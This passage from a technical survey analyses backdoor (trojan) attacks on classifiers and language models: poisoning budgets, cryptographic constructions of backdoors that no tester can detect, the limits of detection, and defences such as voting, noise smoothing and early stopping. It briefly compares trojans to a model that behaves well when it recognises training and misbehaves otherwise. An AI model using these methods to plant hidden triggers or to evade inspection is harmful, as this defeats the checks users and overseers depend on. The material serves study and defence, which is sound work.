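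### Clean accuracy changes only at second order

The poison changes the model's coefficients in proportion to π but lowers clean accuracy only in proportion to π². This is because the clean classifier is the most accurate one for these data, and near a smooth maximum, a small change in the coefficients lowers accuracy roughly in proportion to the square of that change.

The accuracy on each class changes in proportion to π. Relabelling makes −1 slightly more common, which lowers scores near the boundary by π on average. The +1 class loses some accuracy and the −1 class gains the same amount, so the changes cancel in the average. For S = 1.5 and π = 1%, each class changes by about 0.28 percentage points, or one point in 360. A user who scored the classes separately could in principle notice this, but would need a large test set and precise per-class accuracies for an honestly trained model.

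### How strong the trigger must be

A +1 point has an average score of S²/(1 + S²), which is 0.69 for S = 1.5. The trigger has to bring this below zero. When the poison is rare and the trigger strong, the formulas for its effect on the score become simple:

- linear version: −K · πA²/(2 + πA²)
- quadratic version: −K · πA⁴/(4 + πA⁴)

Here K = (1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²), or 1.69 for S = 1.5. To reach a given attack success rate, the attacker needs a fixed value of πA² in the linear version and a fixed value of πA⁴ in the quadratic one. The required trigger strength A is therefore proportional to π^(−1/2) without feature learning and to π^(−1/4) with it. Seddik and Seddik call these the budget curves.

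For an attack success rate of 50% with S = 1.5, πA² must be about 1.38 or πA⁴ about 2.77. This gives the following trigger strengths, in standard deviations of the noise:

| Share of +1 points poisoned | Linear version | Quadratic version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.01% | 118 | 12.9 |

With 100 times fewer poisoned examples, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the linear version (the square root of 100) but only about 3.2 times stronger in the quadratic version (the fourth root of 100).

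Attack success levels off below 100% in both versions. Training with squared error pulls triggered scores towards −1 but not past it, while noise spreads them with a standard deviation of S/(1 + S²). For S = 1.5, the attack fails on about 1.5% of triggered points, however strong the trigger. Feature learning reaches the same ceiling with a weaker trigger.

Seddik and Seddik's result only loosely matches the finding on language models by Souly and colleagues, to which Seddik and Seddik present it as a counterpart. With a fixed trigger, the budget curves require a fixed share of poisoned data, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow with the dataset. In the language model experiments, 250 documents worked for both the smallest and largest models, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times lower for the largest. The quadratic version would need a trigger 2.2 times stronger to make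 up for that drop.

### Whether training finds the trigger direction

The quadratic version has an advantage only if u points at least roughly along the trigger. Seddik and Seddik calculate that the unit becomes useful once its overlap with the trigger direction exceeds about π^(1/4), or 0.32 for π = 1%, where an overlap of 1 means perfect alignment. A random direction in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space of CIFAR-10 images typically has an overlap of 0.02, so a unit frozen in a random direction would contribute almost nothing.

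They also let gradient descent train u together with the other coefficients, with S = 1.5 and π = 10%. The overlap was 0.95 for a trigger of strength 4 and 0.64 for one of strength 16. Attack success was within 0.03 of the best achievable with any u. The training objective does not reward attack success itself, but the unit turns towards the trigger because this helps fit the poisoned labels.

The linear version probably makes lazy training look more limited than it is. A wide network has thousands of frozen units, and a weighted sum of them may approximate the square of t even if no single unit is aligned with the trigger.

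### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested their formulas on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image collections, such as the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST. For the images, their procedure was to measure the mean and spread of each class and then sample 10,000 training points from matching Gaussian clouds. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2, over values of π from 1% to 36%. The attack success rates at π = 1% were:

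| Data | Clean accuracy, quadratic / linear | Success at strength 1 | Success at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.33 |
| MNIST | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.07 | 0.99 / 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.99 / 0.42 |

The MNIST result at strength 1, 0.97 against 0.15, is the most striking, but it does not isolate the effect of the trigger detector. In the theory, the two versions have the same clean accuracy to first order, but here they differ by twelve points. The quadratic model must have learned something else about the digits too, which may account for part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.15. On the synthetic data, where clean accuracy is equal, there is no gap at strength 1 and a clear one at strength 5.

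### When a stronger training trigger helps the defender

Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data and test the model with the same trigger that the attacker used in training. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, drop both assumptions. They study linear classifiers in which the number of weights p and the number of training examples n grow together at a fixed ratio p/n. They vary the trigger's strength in the training data but fix it at test time, because a sticker on a real stop sign can only be so large.

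When the training trigger has zero strength, the poisoned examples are ordinary examples with wrong labels, and they pull the classifier away from the direction that separates the classes. As the trigger gets stronger, the classifier can use it to account for the wrong labels, and its weight along that direction recovers. With a very strong trigger, the classifier approaches the one the clean examples alone would produce.

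This recovery raises clean accuracy only because the training data are limited. With unlimited data, the classifier's weight vector points in the right direction whatever its length, and the sign of the score depends only on that direction. With limited data, the weights also contain random noise from the training sample, which grows with p/n. Lengthening the useful part of the weight vector then makes it larger relative to the noise. Flynn and colleagues applied their formulas to CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and cars, with 3,072 weights and about 9,600 training images. Noise made up about a fifth of the variance of the score, and clean accuracy rose steadily with trigger strength, towards the unpoisoned level.

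In this setting, a high ratio of parameters to examples produces the noise that makes the damage visible, so it does not help to hide the poison. The attacker then needs a strong trigger to keep clean accuracy up.

Attack success, by contrast, rises with training strength, reaches a peak and then falls. For squared error and a training strength α, the classifier's weight along the trigger direction has the form

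aα / (b + cα²),

where a, b and c are positive constants that depend on the data and the share of poison. A weak training trigger leaves little trace in the weights. A very strong one needs only a small weight to get the poisoned examples right, and that small weight hardly reacts to the weaker trigger at test time.

### Why one model has a plateau and the other a peak

The two papers' results differ because they test with different triggers. Testing with the training trigger multiplies the weight by α, giving aα²/(b + cα²), which rises with α and levels off at a/c. Testing with a fixed trigger multiplies the weight by a constant, so the result peaks at the same α as the weight.

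Seddik and Seddik's linear version shows both effects. With S = 1.5 and π = 1%, their formulas give these attack success rates:

| Trigger strength in training | Trigger strength at test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 63% |
| 141 | 141 | 98% |
| 141 | 14 | 13% |

The 13% is not far above the 6.7% of +1 points that an unpoisoned model misclassifies. The quadratic unit behaves the same way. Its coefficient β is largest when πA⁴ is about 4 and falls as 1/A² for larger A.

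Flynn and colleagues also prove that a trigger of a given size does the most damage in the direction where clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, because a given shift is more standard deviations where the noise is small, although they state the opposite in their text. The unused features in Manoj and Blum's proof are the extreme case, since clean data don't vary along them at all.

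### Corruption that does lower the clean score

In the models so far, a small share of poison barely affects clean accuracy. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found a much more visible decline in clean performance. They trained language models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters with varying shares ε of poisoned text, and compared each with a clean model of the same size and training length. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is lower when a model better predicts the next word fragment. The relative rise in perplexity approximately followed a power law, Cε^a, with a non-integer exponent a that changed with model size and training time.

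Each poisoned sequence contained one unusual character repeated ten times, followed by gibberish or French. But Halder and colleagues were studying general damage, so they used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do and did not report whether this trigger worked. The poisoned models had processed less clean text than the clean models by the same point in training, which presumably explains some of the loss.

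The hilltop argument makes a fractional exponent surprising. Halder and colleagues prove a general version of that argument, in which the damage is generally proportional to ε² if the training loss is smooth and the clean model is at its minimum. A hundredfold cut in poison would then reduce the damage 10,000-fold. They attribute the exponents they observed to heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples reduces the harm from poison but loses some of that information. The best compromise depends on ε, and this produces a fractional power.

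One such model, a form of linear regression in which each example affects a single parameter, can be solved exactly. The damage scales as a power of the amount of poison, and the exponent depends on the amount of clean data per parameter. With plenty of data, every parameter receives a little poison, diluted by many clean examples. With little data, a few parameters receive a poisoned example and have almost no clean examples to outweigh it. For one setting of the heavy tail, the exponent is 1 with plenty of data and 0.5 with little, so cutting the poison 100-fold reduces the damage 100-fold in the first case but only 10-fold in the second.

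Halder and colleagues rely on assumptions they have not proved to get from this regression to language models. They treat a limited training time as a limit on extreme examples, and they assume that the training run has roughly the length at which the lost information and the harm from the poison balance. The second-order result applies to a model at a smooth minimum of its loss on clean data, and a language model whose training is stopped early may not be at one.

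### What carries over to deep networks

Flynn and colleagues repeated their experiments with a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, poisoning 5% of the training set with a two-by-two-pixel patch. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, attack success peaked and then fell, and triggers along low-variance directions worked best. Seddik and Seddik trained the same network with and without feature learning, and feature learning reduced the required trigger strength at every poisoning rate they tried. These experiments provide some evidence that the qualitative results hold beyond the solvable models.

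The exact exponents are much less certain. Seddik and Seddik derive them for a single unit trained with squared error on unlimited data with Gaussian noise, and fit them only where at least 1% of one class is poisoned. A different activation function could well give a different power of A. Neither paper's theory covers more than two classes. Text triggers also have no obvious equivalent of distance.

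The formulas are more useful for showing how little spare capacity a trojan needs. As with the thin disc, the memorisation capacity of Seddik and Seddik's quadratic version is strictly zero, yet one unit that clean training leaves idle is enough to hold a trojan that reduces clean accuracy by almost nothing. Even the linear version, which has no extra unit, can hold a trojan if the trigger is strong enough. In this model, the extra unit makes the trojan easier to plant, but the formulas contain no term for any further units the network might have.

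## Proofs about the limits of detection

A trojan can leave a model's accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged, so a user might look for it with a more powerful test. Standard validation gives only a score averaged over ordinary inputs. A tester with more access can run the model on inputs they choose, read its weights, or examine each input as it arrives during use. Since 2022, researchers have proved limits on what all of these methods can detect, mostly with tools from cryptography.

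### The bank and the loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount to approve or refuse the loan. The bank tests it on held-out applications and is satisfied with the results. But the company has planted a trojan, and it sells customers advice on which few bits of an application to change, such as the last digits of the amount, to get the loan approved.

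Goldwasser and colleagues call a trojan undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the trojaned classifier from one that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Black-box undetectability applies to testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers, and white-box undetectability to testers who also have the complete description of the model, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for testers who see only averages such as the expected loss, which is roughly the position of someone running standard validation.

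The black-box proof uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that certifies a message, and only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one, but anyone can check it. The trojaned classifier treats part of its input as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. To find an input on which the two classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof works for any original classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of cryptography depends on it.

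A simpler version, which replaces the signature with a fixed secret code, shows roughly how unlikely an accidental match is. A given input matches a random n-bit code with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For a 64-bit code, the chance that a held-out set of a million applications contains a match is about 5 in 100 trillion. The bank's accuracy figure is therefore correct, and the original classifier would have the same one.

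A backdoor triggered by a digital signature is worse for the user than one whose trigger is absent from ordinary test data. Somebody testing a road-sign classifier could think of trying stickers, but finding an input that reveals the signature backdoor is computationally infeasible.

### Reading the weights

The signature check remains in the weights, where someone who studies them may find it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two narrower kinds of model. Both have one hidden layer with random, fixed incoming weights, and training sets only the final weighted sum. The hidden units compute cosines in one kind, known as random Fourier features, and are ReLUs in the other.

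The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look like ordinary noise but have a faint regularity along one secret direction. Moving an input along that direction shifts many units at once and changes the model's answer. For cosine units, detecting the regularity is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on these problems. For ReLU units, the underlying problem is sparse PCA, the task of deciding whether a cloud of random points spreads slightly further along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. The argument that sparse PCA is hard relies on the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient algorithm can find a fairly small, fully connected group hidden in a random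 network.

White-box undetectability implies that a trojaned model has nearly the same clean accuracy as a clean one. Anyone with the weights and some labelled data can compute a validation score. If the trojan lowered that score noticeably, the score could be used to detect the trojan efficiently, and the proof rules that out.

Surplus dimensions give the trojan room, as in Manoj and Blum's proofs, but here they also hide it. If the secret direction uses 22 of 512 coordinates, there are about 10³⁸ possible choices of coordinates, and the proofs assume that no efficient method avoids searching through them. If there were only ten coordinates in total, a tester could try every choice.

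In practice, all of a network's layers are trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues present their white-box result as a proof of concept. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness of the cosine version in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the key holder's, so the trojan is hidden but gives its owner no special power.

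Their own result covers deep networks and holds even against testers with unlimited computing time. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The trainer knows a secret shift that greatly alters any input but leaves the output almost unchanged, whereas an ordinary trigger changes the output by altering the input slightly. The honest network also has pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, because its first layer compresses the input, but finding such pairs without the secret is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

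The trojan lowers clean accuracy by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee is weak unless the compression ratio n/m is extreme. A ratio of 100 allows a loss of up to about ten percentage points, and a ratio of 10,000 allows up to about one.

### A game with a random trigger

If a tester with the weights can fail, one remaining hope is to catch the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender, played over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

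1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

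The defender knows the full description of the function and can draw as many ordinary inputs as it needs. The clean accuracies of f and f* differ by at most ε. If ε is one in a million, a user would need about a million held-out examples to find one changed answer, and could not tell that answer from an ordinary mistake.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, against the best attacker, the defender's chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class. This chance never drops below one half, since the defender can guess. Defence is therefore reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC dimension.

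### Why voting works, and when it fails

The defender's strategy is to relearn the function from its own answers on ordinary inputs, where even a trojaned function is almost always right:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs and label them with the function.
2. From these examples alone, predict the label of the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with fresh random inputs, many times, and take the majority prediction.
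4. If the majority disagrees with the function's own answer, flag the input.

The sample size m must be much larger than the VC dimension, because a classic learning method mispredicts with probability at most VC dimension/m. But a very large sample will probably include an input on which the trojan changed the answer, which can mislead the prediction. If m is about 1/(5ε), at most one sample in five contains such an input, and the votes from the other samples outweigh the misled ones. Both requirements can hold only if 1/ε is much larger than the VC dimension.

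When ε is larger than that and the VC dimension is d, the attacker can take d points that the class can label in every possible way and make them the only ordinary inputs, all equally likely. The attacker then chooses f's label for each point by a fair coin toss. Reversing the label of one point gives another equally likely labelling, so the trojaned function cannot be told apart from an original one, and the defender can only guess. For a smaller ε, the attacker gives one point most of the probability and each of the others only ε. This attack works only when the trigger is one of the rare points.

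For a VC dimension of one million, the two arguments give these limits:

| Share of ordinary answers changed, ε | Wins guaranteed by voting | Most any defender can win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 1 in 100 million | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 98.5% | 99.95% |

In the last row, each vote uses 200 million labelled inputs. The prediction method also takes exponential time, so the guarantee concerns what is possible in principle.

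A trojan that changes fewer ordinary answers is therefore easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to notice in validation. A function that departs from a simple rule on only a tiny set of inputs has to be unusual, and relearning it from ordinary examples removes those departures.

The two-layer network that Zhang and colleagues constructed has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so a guarantee would need ε far below 0.002%. But the attacker's winning strategy uses ordinary inputs whose true labels are random. Labels of photographs are not random, so a defender with real data may do much better than the theorem guarantees. The trigger in the game is also a single input drawn from ordinary data, while a sticker has to work on any sign.

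### Why the trigger must be random

If the attacker could see the trigger x* before choosing the original function, the defender could be forced to guess, even for a class of functions with VC dimension one. Christiano and colleagues give an example using locks, functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker chooses as the original f the lock that opens on x*, and as f* a lock that opens on some other random input. The two functions disagree at x* and almost nowhere else, so the rules are satisfied. Whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*, it sees a lock that opens at a random place and an input that almost certainly doesn't open it.

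Here the attacker removes an exception from the original function, and the resulting function looks normal. The random draw prevents this because it comes after the choice of f, so the attacker can't build the exception in beforehand.

Actual attackers choose their triggers rather than drawing them at random. Christiano and colleagues study the game because they see trojans as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate when it recognises training and to misbehave otherwise. That model's trigger isn't random either. It comes from the training data and the network's design, and a defence that relies on relearning may reproduce the fault, since learning produced it.

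### Possible in principle, infeasible in practice

Limiting the defender to efficient algorithms changes the result. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, voting becomes efficient and the class is defendable. Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates whose number grows as a power of the input length n, are not defendable. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs that give the same answers it came from.

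The original circuit computes a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The function can't feasibly be relearned from examples, so the voting defence fails. The trojaned circuit computes the same function with one output flipped, and obfuscation hides the change. Even with the whole circuit and the trigger, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing whether the circuit is trojaned.

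The trojan changes one input in 2ⁿ, so ε, the fraction of inputs changed, is 2⁻ⁿ. The VC dimension can't exceed the number of bits in a circuit's description, because every labelling needs its own description, so it grows only as a power of n. For large n, ε is therefore far below 1/VC dimension, and a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, so the only obstacle is the amount of computation required.

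Neural networks can compute any Boolean circuit, so in principle they can contain such trojans. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this particular construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obscure in a looser sense.

Some classes are easy to defend by other means. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose that the inputs are random bits, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the original and trojaned trees disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, where ε is one in a trillion. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If the two trees disagree at the trigger, they disagree on every input that follows the same two paths, so the two depths must add up to at least 40, and one of them must be 20 or more. A random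 trigger reaches such a deep leaf in the original tree with probability at most 0.1%, so the deep leaf is almost always in the trojaned tree. A defender who flags any input that reaches depth 20 will therefore almost always be right. The check uses the path the tree took to its answer, so it needs only one run of the tree on the input in question. Christiano and colleagues would like a similar check for neural networks but don't have one.

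### Trained image networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA argument to image classifiers that are already trained. The method alters only the last layers, which turn the network's summary of an image into class scores. It adds random noise to some of the weights, plus a faint pattern along a secret direction with few non-zero coordinates. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 9% of its range.

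Their proof compares the trojaned network with a reference network that has the noise but not the pattern. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The reference is also harmless, because it makes nearly the same predictions as the original network, and its accuracy stays within 0.2 points. A detector that flags the trojaned network must then also flag a clean one about as often. Choudhary and colleagues tested three network designs on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on German traffic signs (GTSRB), with ten runs each:

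| Data | Network | Clean accuracy, honest | Clean accuracy, trojaned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
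| GTSRB | Small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the trojaned networks score 1.5 to 8 points below the baseline. In the full results, the gap ranges from 0.2 points for the vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to 9.1 points for ResNet-18.

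### Whether a validator could notice

A validator who knew what accuracy a clean model should reach would notice most of these losses. On 10,000 test images, the sampling error for an accuracy of 87% is about a third of a point, and the trojaned ResNet-18 lost 8.5 points on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, against 0.6 for the reference network. If both accuracies were normally distributed, rejecting every model below 85.5% would catch about 95% of the trojaned networks and fewer than 2% of the reference ones. That is an advantage of more than 0.9, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. Three published trojan detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across the nine settings.

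Under the theorem, the tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers become wider. The tester has access to ordinary data, so the proof covers validation. The experimental results don't contradict this limit, but they show that little follows from it about networks of this size. At the widths in the experiment, a plain accuracy check could still separate most of the trojaned convolutional networks from clean ones. It would do much worse on the vision transformers, whose losses in accuracy are close to the ordinary variation between runs.

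Someone who downloads a network from a public repository usually has no clean version to compare it with, so an accuracy of 78% might just mean the network is mediocre. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% on CIFAR-10 for its own clean ResNet-18, which started from weights trained on ImageNet. That is seven points above Choudhary and colleagues' clean network, so ordinary training choices can affect accuracy nearly as much as the trojan does.

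Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof's reference network doesn't occur naturally, since nobody ordinarily adds random noise to a finished classifier. Choudhary and colleagues answer that a sound detector has to pass any network that behaves like a clean one, however its weights were produced. That is right for a detector that must never reject a harmless network, but a repository might be less strict. If added noise leaves a recognisable mark, the repository could refuse every network with that mark and lose very few harmless ones, and the theorem doesn't apply to this rule.

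Eggen and colleagues' own method strengthens a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable. Their trojaned ResNet-18s lost between 0 and 9 points of clean accuracy, and their vision transformers at most 3. The trigger meant to turn deer into horses worked on 90% of pictures in the trojaned ResNet-18 and on 64% in the clean one. For one pair of tissue types, the vision transformer figures were 100% and 96%, so in that case the planted change added almost nothing.

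### Triggers that look like natural features

A clean network can already respond to a trigger, and Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nothing distinguishes a trojan from such an ordinary quirk unless the defender makes further assumptions. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the label as "cat", which was still correct. A network trained on these pictures tended to label other pictures "cat" when someone added a hat to them. Pictures of cats in hats could have entered the dataset without any attacker.

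Some inputs act like triggers even when nobody has tampered with the model. Adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards the answer "tennis ball", and earlier work had found that antlers push CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, so carrying the attacker's sticker and having antlers are both features. They argue from examples, without a formal proof, that the data alone are not enough to tell which feature was planted.

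Every defence that searches the training data therefore relies on some assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Defences that look for small triggers miss a hat used as a trigger, and those that look for examples that damage clean accuracy miss attacks with correct labels. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with the feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. To estimate this for a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. Under this assumption they prove guarantees for a detection method, which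 also worked against a range of standard attacks. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method would remove the wrong examples.

Christiano and colleagues avoid this difficulty by choosing the trigger at random, so the attacker can't rely on a quirk that was there from the start. Their defender also works on a finished model and doesn't have to sort the training data.

Another reply, in line with Manoj and Blum's definition of a trigger, is that a feature's origin matters less if the user cares only about wrong answers. A classifier that labels a dog in a hat as a cat is wrong, whoever put the hats in the data. This reply helps someone who tests a model on pictures with hats, but not someone who must decide which training pictures to delete.

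### Trojans that nobody took care to hide

Most of these proofs concern trojans designed to be hard to find, in model classes chosen to make a proof possible. None of them implies that the trojans in BadNets, which came from ordinary training on doctored examples, are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably does not meet their definition of undetectability, because spectral methods have found trojans of this kind. These methods look for a direction in the network's internal representation along which poisoned examples stand out. The proofs do rule out a general test that would catch every trojan, including those built to defeat it.

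A user can also disable a trojan without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with different random noise added. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, the averaged model gives nearly the same output with and without the trigger. But more noise makes answers to ordinary inputs worse, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Further training on clean data is less dependable, because the paper's signature-based trojans can survive it.

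Because their white-box attacks tamper only with the random numbers, another possible defence is for the user to supply those numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The company would have to do considerably more computation than training alone requires. The method also works only when the user can specify the procedure in advance, so it suits a customer renting computing power better than one paying for expertise.

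## Experiments that vary the capacity of the model

Most trojans that researchers have studied come from ordinary training on poisoned examples, a case that the proofs about detection mostly don't cover. Experimenters can study these trojans by enlarging, shrinking or constraining the model, then measuring whether it still learns the trigger and how its accuracy on clean inputs changes.

An experimenter can change a model's capacity by changing the number of parameters, the penalty on large weights, the length of training or the amount of clean data the model has to fit. Until 2024, most experiments found that larger or less constrained models were easier to trojan. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to trojan language models of very different sizes. The experiments did not change the same things, so the two findings do not necessarily contradict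 each other.

### A penalty on large weights

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, left the number of parameters alone and varied how freely training could use them. Most of their experiments used small classifiers that minimise

L(clean examples) + β · L(poisoned examples) + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, λ sets the strength of the penalty on long ones, and β sets how much the poison counts. At β = 0 the model ignores the poison, and at β = 1 the poison counts in full. Cinà and colleagues raised β gradually and plotted the loss on triggered test images. If the loss drops steeply at the start of this curve, the model learns the trigger easily.

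Their formula for the start of the curve helps explain how a penalty can block a trigger and spare the task. When β rises slightly above zero, the poisoned data shift the weights in each direction in proportion to 1/(h + 2λ), where h is the curvature of the clean loss, or how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their best values in that direction. Ordinary images constrain the weights that the task depends on, so h is large there. In the corner of a digit image, where ordinary pixels are always dark, h is practically zero and only the penalty limits the weight. Suppose h is 10 in a direction that the task uses and 0.01 in the trigger's direction. Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 then cuts the response to the trigger 67-fold, while the task's weight keeps about 83% of its unpenalised value.

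Cinà and colleagues trained these classifiers on pairs of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or photographs of aeroplanes and frogs. Each pair had 1,500 training images, of which they poisoned a tenth. They tried ten penalty strengths for linear classifiers and fifty combinations of settings for a more flexible kind that can draw curved boundaries. Some settings gave high clean accuracy and little response to the trigger. For the flexible classifiers, these settings combined strong penalties with gently curved boundaries. For linear classifiers, Cinà and colleagues at one point say that these settings have weak penalties, which does not fit their learning curves or their advice to penalise as strongly as accuracy allows. A larger or more visible trigger left fewer such settings, because a strong trigger needs only a small weight.

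Varying the strength of the penalty provides some of the best evidence that a trojan needs spare capacity, because it measures capacity independently of whether the attack worked. The argument from successful attacks has no such independent measure. But the classifiers that learned the trigger had exactly as many parameters as those that did not, so counting parameters would not have distinguished them.

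### Stopping before the model learns the trigger

The length of training can have a similar effect. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Zhu, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on poisoned data. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Here the dataset consisted of film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative. The model learned to classify reviews first and learned the trigger later. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried to stop it before it learned the trigger, by making fewer passes through the data, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step), or forcing all changes to the model through a bottleneck of a few numbers.

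When the trigger was a meaningless word, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut attack success from 97.15% to 8.11%. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. The defence worked much less well against two other triggers, a fixed sentence and a biblical writing style:

| Restriction | Fixed sentence: clean accuracy, % | Fixed sentence: attack success, % | Biblical style: clean accuracy, % | Biblical style: attack success, % |
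|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32 | 94.6 | 100 | 94.7 | 86.0 |
| Bottleneck of 4 | 94.0 | 98.4 | 94.0 | 61.5 |
| Bottleneck of 1 | 92.8 | 42.2 | 91.4 | 60.9 |
| 10 passes through the data | 94.9 | 99.9 | 94.2 | 86.2 |
| 1 pass through the data | 90.8 | 35.2 | 93.8 | 61.8 |

The bottleneck does not seem to reduce the model's capacity, although Zhu and colleagues describe it that way. Their formula multiplies the few bottleneck numbers by a large matrix to get the full list of changes to the model. Training adjusts that matrix too, so even a single non-zero number in the bottleneck can produce any list of changes. The bottleneck does alter the path that training takes, probably by slowing it down, which would explain why fewer passes and smaller steps have much the same effect.

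Besides blocking triggers, the defence also makes the model worse at learning other things that are rare in its training data, some of which a user may want. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles that the model had to sort by topic. With a bottleneck of 32, it classified 94.6% of the reviews and 95.4% of the news articles correctly. With a bottleneck of 1, it still classified 92.2% of the reviews correctly, but only 71.2% of the news articles.

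Networks do not always learn the ordinary task before the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues note that in earlier work on image networks, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. They suggest that a pretrained model has a head start on the ordinary task because it already has the features it needs. In their test on a pretrained image network, early stopping with a low learning rate gave some protection against a small patch trigger but none against a trigger pattern spread across the whole image.

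These results support the claim that more freedom in training makes a trojan easier to plant. They do not show that the restrained model lacked the capacity to learn the trigger, because the same model learned it when trained for longer.

### Image networks of different sizes

Cinà and colleagues also compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, which has roughly twice as many parameters, on ten classes of photographs. Both networks started from pretrained weights.

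| Share of training images poisoned | Passes through the data | Attack success, ResNet-18 / ResNet-50, % | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 / ResNet-50, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6 / 72.0 | 95.9 / 97.8 |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6 / 80.7 | 97.4 / 98.8 |
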